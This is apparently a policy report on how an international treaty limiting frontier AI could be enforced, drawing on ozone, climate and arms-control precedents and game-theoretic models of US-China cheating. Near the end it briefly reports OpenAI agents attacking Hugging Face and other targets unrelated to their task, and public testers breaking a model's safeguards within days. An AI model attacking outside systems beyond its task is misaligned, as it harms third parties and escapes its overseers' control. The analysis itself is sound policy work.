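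A state that hasn't joined the protocol can keep trading if the members find that it fully complies with the limits and it submits data to show this. But a member that rejects the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so whenever the members add a chemical, any state that rejects the new limits risks trade restrictions on it.

The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer cannot tell which solvent cleaned a finished circuit board. The wider import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would face the same problem, because an officer could not tell from a car's brakes which AI model helped design them.

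Trade restrictions alone did not win over China and India, which objected to giving up cheap refrigerants to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries also got at least ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the threat of trade restrictions and the fund together.

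### How the members dealt with Russia

A committee of ten member states handles breaches of the protocol. It can question a government, publish its findings and recommend a response, but the full meeting of members decides what to do. In 1993 the committee invited nine governments to explain why they had not reported basic data on their use of the chemicals. Six came, and five supplied the data at the meeting or shortly before it. Threats to cut funding sometimes worked when embarrassment did not. The members threatened to cut off Mauritania's funding and got results almost immediately, according to Victor.

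Russia was a much harder case. Industrialised countries had to stop using CFCs by January 1996. In 1995 Russia and four other formerly communist countries warned that they might miss the deadline and said they wanted five more years. The committee declined to change the rules and asked Russia, Belarus and Ukraine for plans to comply. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects, would cover much of the cost only if the committee approved the plans. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its basic data and supplied the full figures only when the committee required them for this approval.

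The members also restricted Russia's exports. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could sell the chemicals to certain former Soviet republics but had to make sure nobody re-exported them to other members. Russia had hoped to earn foreign currency from such sales and objected strongly, but the members adopted the decision "by consensus" despite its dissent. Any future payments would depend on Russia settling its problems with the committee.

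Russia used 13,955 tonnes of the banned chemicals in 1996, weighted by their damage to ozone, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. Its factories were a larger problem because they had 47% of the world's idle capacity to make such chemicals. edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reported that ten governments and the Global Environment Facility put up $26.2 million to close them. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) records that production of CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, stopped at the end of 2000. Output had risen from about 14,200 to 29,000 weighted tonnes over the previous two years. The members confirmed a complete phase-out for 2001, five years late.

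Donors spent about $70 million on Russia's phase-out, including grants to the companies that used the chemicals. That was cheap, and it worked because Russia wanted the money more than its old chemical plants. A government that valued its AI programme as a source of military power would ask for far more money, and might refuse any amount.

The members never agreed on tougher penalties. Victor explains that many developing countries had joined to escape the trade ban without knowing whether they could meet their obligations, so they resisted strong punishments for failure. An AI treaty could have the same difficulty if its founders push reluctant states to join, because those states would add to the votes against penalising a breach. The drafters would do better to settle the penalties before pressing others to sign.

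Members have also been lenient about the trade ban. Russia broke it in 2009 by exporting 70.2 tonnes of CFC substitutes to a state that had not accepted the limits on them. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*, the members took no further action because Russia had since tightened its procedures.

### The CFCs that nobody reported

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and in 2018 outside scientists discovered that somebody was making a banned chemical without reporting it. They had been measuring CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, at remote stations around the world. Its concentration should have fallen steadily after the global phase-out in 2010, but the decline had slowed by about half. This meant that emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, and the pattern of measurements pointed to East Asia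 as the source.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers and accused 18 companies of using CFC-11. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes the group's explanation that some foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11 because the substitute they used became expensive after China tightened its building standards and began to phase the substitute out. Five years earlier, the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay China up to $385 million to stop making such substitutes by 2030 (ACHR News, *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs*, 2013).

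China's delegation first denounced the campaigners' report as baseless. Within four months, Chinese officials had inspected 1,172 companies and found two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, and China told the other members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It then equipped inspectors with portable detectors, offered rewards to whistleblowers and raised its fines. Japan had warned that it might struggle to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing the gas. The members never formally blamed or penalised China, but they did bring the fund into their review of illegal production, which Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* said made financial penalties possible.

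Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the illegal production began. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) identifies stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere as the probable cause. But scientists had traced only 40 to 60% of the earlier increase to eastern China, and inspectors there found very little CFC-11 compared with the amount in the air, so some of those responsible may never have been identified.

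This case is encouraging for mild enforcement, but the Chinese government had little reason to protect a few hidden workshops that were damaging its reputation. Exposure might have achieved much less if a government had ordered the production. Detection also depended on a gas that drifts around the world and stays in the air for decades, whereas a secret training run leaves nothing in the air to measure. Even with that gas, detection took about five years.

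### Why Kyoto's penalty did not hold Canada

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, and on paper its penalties were stricter than any in the ozone treaty. A country that exceeded its limit in 2008–2012 would have to cut an extra 1.3 tonnes in the following period for every excess tonne, and would lose the right to sell emission permits.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were nearly a fifth above that level. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice that December and left the Kyoto Protocol a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, and it never made the extra cuts.

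Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make extra cuts in the next period as a penalty. But it could offset the penalty by negotiating an easier limit for that period, or refuse to accept a new limit at all. The parties also never adopted the amendment needed to make penalties legally binding. Canada lost no trade by leaving the protocol, and other countries traded as before with the United States, which had never ratified it.

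An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if its penalty for exceeding a training cap were a lower cap the next year. A state that had ignored the first cap would probably ignore the lower one too.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that no world government can make countries keep an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given what everyone else is doing.

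A simple version of Barrett's model shows how demanding this is. Suppose ten countries are identical. Each unit of pollution that one country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country that does it *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. If *k* countries form a coalition and do what is best for the group, each cuts *k* units.

| Members of the treaty | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
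|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 (for every country) | – |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

All ten countries would be far better off with a full treaty, but each would do better still by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts. Countries would leave until only three remained. Barrett found more generally that when cooperation would bring large gains, a self-enforcing treaty tends either to have few members or to require little of them.

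A penalty would keep all ten countries in the treaty if the other nine could impose a loss of more than 31.5 on any country that left. Three members could not threaten a loss that large, so Barrett stresses the need for a critical mass. The Montreal Protocol helped to provide one by requiring ratification by at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption before it could enter into force.

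Members must also want to carry out the threat if it comes to that. They would have wanted to enforce the trade ban on CFCs because it protected their own companies from cheaper competitors in countries without limits. Even without the ban, some countries had good reason to cut CFCs. A 1988 US government analysis estimated that doing so would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country joined in. Kyoto asked governments to pay much more for benefits that would mostly go to other countries.

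### A small tariff and a large club

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) simulates a world of 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. Members penalize outsiders by putting the same tariff on all imports from them, whether or not producing the goods caused much pollution.

Without a tariff, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $50 a tonne, the tariff had to be about 5% to get most of the benefit of full cooperation. At $100 a tonne, few regions joined even with a 10% tariff, because joining cost more than paying the tariff.

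The results depend on generous assumptions. The first is that each region pursues its own economic interest and decides only once, so a new president cannot later take a country out of the club. Another is that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to authorise the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a large country that had rejected the club would have little reason to respect that change. Members are also willing to impose the tariff because they gain from it through better terms of trade.

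The failure at $100 matters as much for AI as the success at $25. A modest tariff, like a blacklist, might get data centres licensed but would probably not end frontier development. Raising the tariff would help only as long as members were willing to bear the cost of a trade war.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could seriously harm a non-member's AI industry by themselves with an embargo on advanced chips, but their own companies would lose sales. A ban on importing AI services from non-members would be easier to sustain because members' AI companies would gain from it, much as their chemical companies gained from the ban on CFCs.

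Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, and people kept their refrigerators. Common safety standards for AI would resemble the ozone treaty, because companies could keep selling AI if they built it more carefully. Under a ban on superintelligence, companies would have no such substitute to sell.

### Whether nuclear aid restrained states or tempted them

Aid can be withdrawn from a state that breaks a treaty, but it can also help a state do what the treaty forbids. Researchers have studied this danger most closely for nuclear technology. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive help with that technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons.

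In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a military threat. Reactors and training gave them scientists who could handle radioactive material, which made a bomb seem cheaper and more achievable. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

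Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling spent fuel. The agency also inspects states for compliance with the treaty, so its assistance may have made that work harder.

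Critics of Fuhrmann, including Christoph Bluth, questioned whether nuclear aid caused countries to seek weapons. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, and most countries that received help never sought weapons. In 2017 Nicholas Miller argued that civilian programmes also restrain governments, and found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. A civilian programme attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project beside it easier to discover, and it leaves the country dependent on foreign fuel, parts and loans. In the mid-1970s the United States and Canada threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium.

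These findings can be reconciled because a country keeps skills and fuel-cycle technology after its relationship with the supplier ends, whereas a supplier can withhold fuel from a power reactor that depends on imports. A donor who wants influence should therefore prefer aid that the recipient will continue to need.

### Which AI benefits could be taken back

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and co-authors, 2025) describes three things that richer states and companies could share: access to AI models, the resources needed to build and run them (such as computing power), and some of the money made from AI. The table covers what would happen if the recipient later broke a treaty.

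| Benefit | Could it be withdrawn? | What the violator would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Yes, almost at once | Finished work, and possibly a copy trained on the model's answers |
| Downloaded model weights | No | The model, but not later versions |
| Time on a foreign data centre | Yes, almost at once | Any model it had already copied out |
| Chips on its own territory | Only if the chips have a remote lock or someone collects them | Working chips, without replacements or repairs |
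| A share of AI revenue | Yes, from the next payment | Everything already paid |
| Training for engineers and officials | No | The skills |

Donors can also monitor how a recipient uses a hosted model or rented computing power, which they could not easily do with a downloaded model. A treaty could protect hospitals and other innocent users from a sudden shut-off by letting suppliers cut off large training jobs first and keep essential public services running.

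Withdrawing money is slower but safer, because it leaves no machinery behind. The effect depends on the amount. If a levy on AI companies raised $10 billion a year for 100 countries, each would receive an average of $100 million a year. The prospect of losing that could persuade a small state to admit inspectors, but it would hardly affect a state that expected to make billions from an illegal project.

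The World Bank approved the aid to Russia in three stages, so it could adjust or cancel later projects when companies failed to deliver. But a maker of medical sprays accepted new equipment that worked without CFCs and then kept using CFCs, and the bank concluded that the Russian government should return at least part of the money. Recovering a grant is much harder than withholding the next one, and donors who gave an AI recipient all its chips in the first year would have the same problem.

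Several treaty proposals would create another benefit that could be withheld from states that break the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want a single international laboratory to develop the most powerful models, while national laboratories stay below a compute threshold. If the international laboratory ran its models on its own computers, members could use them without possessing them, and a state that broke the treaty could lose access. This would be a serious penalty if the models were better than anything a state could build itself, but governments would then also fight over who controlled the laboratory.

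### Aid as a right and aid as a condition

Donors and recipients often disagree about what aid is for. Donors may see it as payment for keeping the rules. Many developing countries see it as something they are owed, and the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building supports their view by calling for equal opportunities without attaching conditions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains both ideas. It calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" but requires states to exercise it in line with their promise not to build weapons. Iran has relied on that right for two decades, while its critics have relied on the condition attached to it.

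The two views lead to different kinds of aid. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) calls for every country to have some computing power of its own, partly to strengthen its autonomy. An enforcer would prefer to rent countries computing power located abroad. The least advanced countries may get both. Because their expected returns are often too low to attract private investors, the UN suggests a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud services.

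Conditions on aid can also punish a government for being poor. In 2024, 59% of UN member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy. Such a state might fail to register its chips because it has nobody to do the work, and cutting its aid would make the failure permanent. The ozone treaty's members dealt with this problem by paying countries to collect data before demanding it, and gave them a year or two before threatening to stop the money. Victor considers such threats useful in extreme cases but a poor response to governments that are trying to comply.

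An AI treaty could split aid into two kinds. Every country would get training, small models and enough computing power for its universities and public services, whether or not it joined. Only members in good standing would get time on large clusters, access to the most capable models and a share of revenue. A government would then keep the basic aid even if inspectors reported a violation, but it could still lose the members' benefits.

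Victor pointed out that if the Multilateral Fund ran short, developing countries could make their compliance depend on more money. Recipients that accepted limits on AI would want a similar condition, so that they could refuse to keep the limits if the promised chips or payments never came. Donors would have to accept that failing to deliver could release other members from their duties, because poorer countries have few other ways to penalise a rich state that breaks its promises.

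## Whether the United States and China can be held to a treaty

The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions and withstand most other penalties, so the main deterrent to either breaking a treaty on frontier AI would be the other's response. The treaty would last only while both preferred keeping it to breaking it and facing that response.

### Why rivals can keep a bargain without a judge

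Game theorists model this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two governments agree to cap AI training, and each decides every year whether to keep to the cap or secretly exceed it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one year, with the American payoff first.

| | China keeps the cap | China exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States exceeds it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

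If they faced this choice only once, both would exceed the cap, because each does better by exceeding it, whatever the other does. Each would get 1, although both could have had 3.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose each government keeps the cap until it discovers a violation and then races for good. Let *d* be how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's. Restraint pays if:

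3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … ≥ 5 + *d* + *d*² + …

This holds when *d* is at least 0.5. At 0.9, for example, restraint is worth 30 in total and cheating only 14.

The weight *d* depends on trust as well as patience. A president who discounts the future by 10% a year, but sees a 50% chance each year that the treaty will collapse anyway, has a *d* of 0.45 and would do better to cheat now. Wagman similarly argues that restraint makes sense for either country only if that country is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

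In the model, if a violation goes unnoticed for *n* years, restraint is still in a state's interest as long as *d*ⁿ is at least 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, the treaty would survive even if inspectors took six years to detect a violation.

### When one violation wins for good

All of this assumes that the cheated government can still respond when it finds out. It might not be able to if the secret project has produced a superintelligence that could disarm it.

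Suppose a year of cheating has some chance of giving the violator permanent dominance, worth 10 a year, and otherwise leads to discovery and an open race. With *d* at 0.9, the totals are:

| Chance that one violation wins for good | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 22 | 30 |
| 20% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 55 | 30 |

Cooperation breaks down when a violator's chance of winning reaches about 20%. More patience would barely raise this limit, to about 22% even if *d* were almost 1, because a government that cares more about the distant future also cares more about dominating it. Harsher punishment would help a little more. If a violator who failed to win got nothing in later years, instead of 1 a year, the limit would be about 28%. As the chance of winning approaches certainty, no later penalty can deter a violator, because nobody would be left who could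 impose it.

The treaty would have to stop projects before they succeed. If a secret project left alone had a 60% chance of winning, the other side would have to stop about two-thirds of such projects to bring that chance below 20%. It could do that with monitors inside data centres, control over chips or, without a treaty, the threat of sabotage.

Self-interest could also deter the two governments from cheating if they doubted that the winner would control the superintelligence it built. Suppose a government considers losing control ten times as bad as dominance is good. Even if it were certain to build a superintelligence first, cheating would no longer be in its interest once it put the chance of losing control above about 7%. If it considered losing control only twice as bad, the threshold would be 24%. Leaders' beliefs about this danger could therefore matter more than any penalty in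 the treaty.

### How earlier arms limits ended

Great powers have limited their most important weapons before, without anyone above them to enforce the limits.

| Treaty | In force | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Battleship tonnage, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | Japan gave two years' notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Missile defences at two sites each, later one | The United States gave six months' notice |
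| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia | Its 15-year term ran out |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |

The naval treaty also limited the size of ships and guns, including designs nobody had yet built, which makes it a useful precedent for a compute cap. It had no inspectors, and some navies built ships heavier than they admitted. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build more cruisers instead. AI developers under a cap on training would similarly put more effort into better algorithms and data.

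Japan's navy resented being limited to three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to each of the American and British navies. Japan demanded equality in the 1930s, did not get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China might object to an AI treaty for the same reason. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Even an equal cap on training runs would leave the United States with its lead in chips.

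The ABM Treaty limited a technology that might have let one side win. A country with a reliable missile shield could have struck first and survived the retaliation, so each side gained from leaving itself open to attack. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. No court or council could have made them comply, but the prospect of a future deal did, as the repeated game predicts. But the radar took years to build and could not have won a war by itself, so the United States was able to wait six years.

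The same treaty shows how easily a great power can leave. It had no end date, but a party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush used this clause in December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, although the Senate had approved the treaty by a large majority. Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty, which had never taken effect.

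The United States has also left a treaty in response to a breach. After concluding that Russia had broken their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it complained for years and then withdrew in 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles the treaty had banned.

### When a limit on AI should end

A government might accept a limit on AI more readily if it knew what conditions would end the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper presented in July, surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and ozone. None of them sets criteria for deciding that its purpose has been achieved and its limits can be lifted. They mostly set out what happens if a state wants to leave early.

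Finke recommends a five-year agreement capping the computing power used in training. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer inspired this two-stage design, but Finke would impose limits from the start instead of adding them later, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did.

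Writing conditions now for lifting the cap later would be difficult. A requirement that AI has stopped causing serious incidents would be simple to check, but a quiet period under the cap would be weak evidence of what would happen without it, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Tests of a model's safeguards can mislead too. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A panel of experts could weigh all the evidence, but governments might disagree with the panel about which risks matter.

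In the repeated game, a fixed term weakens the incentive to comply. If both sides know that the treaty ends in year five, neither has a future deal to lose by cheating that year. Expecting this, they have less reason to comply in year four, and so on back to the first year. But with the payoffs above and no chance of a decisive win, even a one-in-nine chance of a lasting successor treaty would give both sides enough reason to comply in the final year. Finke raises the more practical concern that developers who expect the cap to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race.

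A party could leave before the five years were up by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, could get enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building a data centre for them. Members would then need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the site opened. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

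The reasoning works for a threat from outside but not for a withdrawal by the United States or China. Either country already has the data centres it would need and could begin a huge training run on the day its notice expired, leaving the other only four months to prepare. MIRI's draft would require a withdrawing state to surrender its large chip clusters, but neither country is likely to do so.

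### Devices for binding a leading state

If reputation and self-interest are not enough, governments could try to make cheating physically harder. Finke mentions proposals for the parties to hold the keys to each other's AI hardware. For example, every AI chip might stop working unless it received a new code each month, signed by both governments. If American inspectors found an illegal training run in China, Washington could halt it by withholding its signature, without a court, an embargo or an air strike. This would make a violation less likely to succeed, which seems more useful than a penalty, judging by the repeated game.

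The locks on the chips would have to withstand a government with its own chip engineers and years of physical access, and no existing lock can do that. They would also have to cover the millions of chips already in use and the ones China makes itself. Each country would be giving its rival the power to shut down chips in its hospitals and banks as well as its laboratories, and someone might hack the system or use it in a dispute over Taiwan. China is already wary of such controls. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

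Manheim's public declaration that defectors should lose more than they gained relies on a different enforcer, the superintelligence itself. A superintelligence would learn of the declaration, probably from its training data. If it shared human values, it might punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. A leader who expected this would have less reason to cheat. The declaration would take almost no resources and would not need every state's agreement.

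This would work only if developers knew how to build a superintelligence that cares more about fairness than about obeying its makers. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, which is much of the reason for wanting a treaty. A government that broke the rules would try to build a loyal system instead. Manheim accepts that such a system might ignore the declaration, but considers it so untrustworthy that building it would be self-defeating. Leaders who disagree with him on that point would be the most tempted to cheat.

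A more modest idea is to make today's AI agents keep treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions loyally unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For instance, an agent ordered to attack another country's power grid would refuse if the treaty forbade it. The deploying state would be legally responsible for the agent's actions, and the treaty could name a tribunal to settle disputed interpretations. Other governments could then rely on the agents' design instead of monitoring every order they receive, so the deploying state would have to reveal fewer secrets.

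Such agents could also help enforce a training cap if AI systems do most AI research. A government planning an illegal training run would then need either human researchers or agents without the restriction. But it could secretly keep a set of unrestricted agents, and its rival cannot check which version is running everywhere. The agents would also have to interpret vague clauses correctly and resist being persuaded to ignore them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a discouraging recent case in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task.

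### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to new safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would help the United States learn about China's progress and weaknesses. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

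That month several leaders called for more. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes the opening week of the UN General Assembly. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump, the same day, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Security Council to support common standards for testing models.

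Trump was still willing to deal with China directly. Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States the day after Trump's speech, and the two governments agreed to continue the AI dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Xinhua reported. They also promised to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Linking AI to trade gives each side something to offer in return for restraint, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the safety talks.

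Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). MIRI's plan also establishes secure communication lines before setting limits. The United States and the Soviet Union followed the same order in the Cold War, opening their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the ABM Treaty.

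Pressure for limits has also come from the industry. In September Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could catch up. Under this proposal, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

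*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposal as "fearmongering" and that Trump showed no interest. Singer thinks Beijing reacted this way because it fears the United States wants to contain China's economy, and that its reaction could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Such signs would lower the value of winning in the repeated game.

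Beijing's suspicion is understandable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but a rival government could also ask why the leader in that race should decide when everyone slows down.

Amodei also wants Washington to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. Keeping them weakens the offer, because China would be accepting limits without getting the chips, and a chip ban already in force cannot deter a future violation. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to win a deal that binds both countries. The threat would work only if China believed Washington's promise not to throttle it once it had agreed. Washington could reinforce that promise by allowing more chip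 sales for each year that inspectors confirmed compliance, although China would keep the chips if the deal later failed.

The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости in *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). By July, American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a backdrop for such a meeting, according to sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). A binding limit is very unlikely, because one of the summit's official themes is "supporting super intelligence", according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), and G20 ministers have already backed national sovereignty over AI. Britain takes over the presidency afterwards, and its prime minister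 has offered to act as an "honest broker" between the powers, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Trump and Xi could make the incident channel more useful without a broker or a treaty by deciding who answers it, which incidents each side must report and how quickly.
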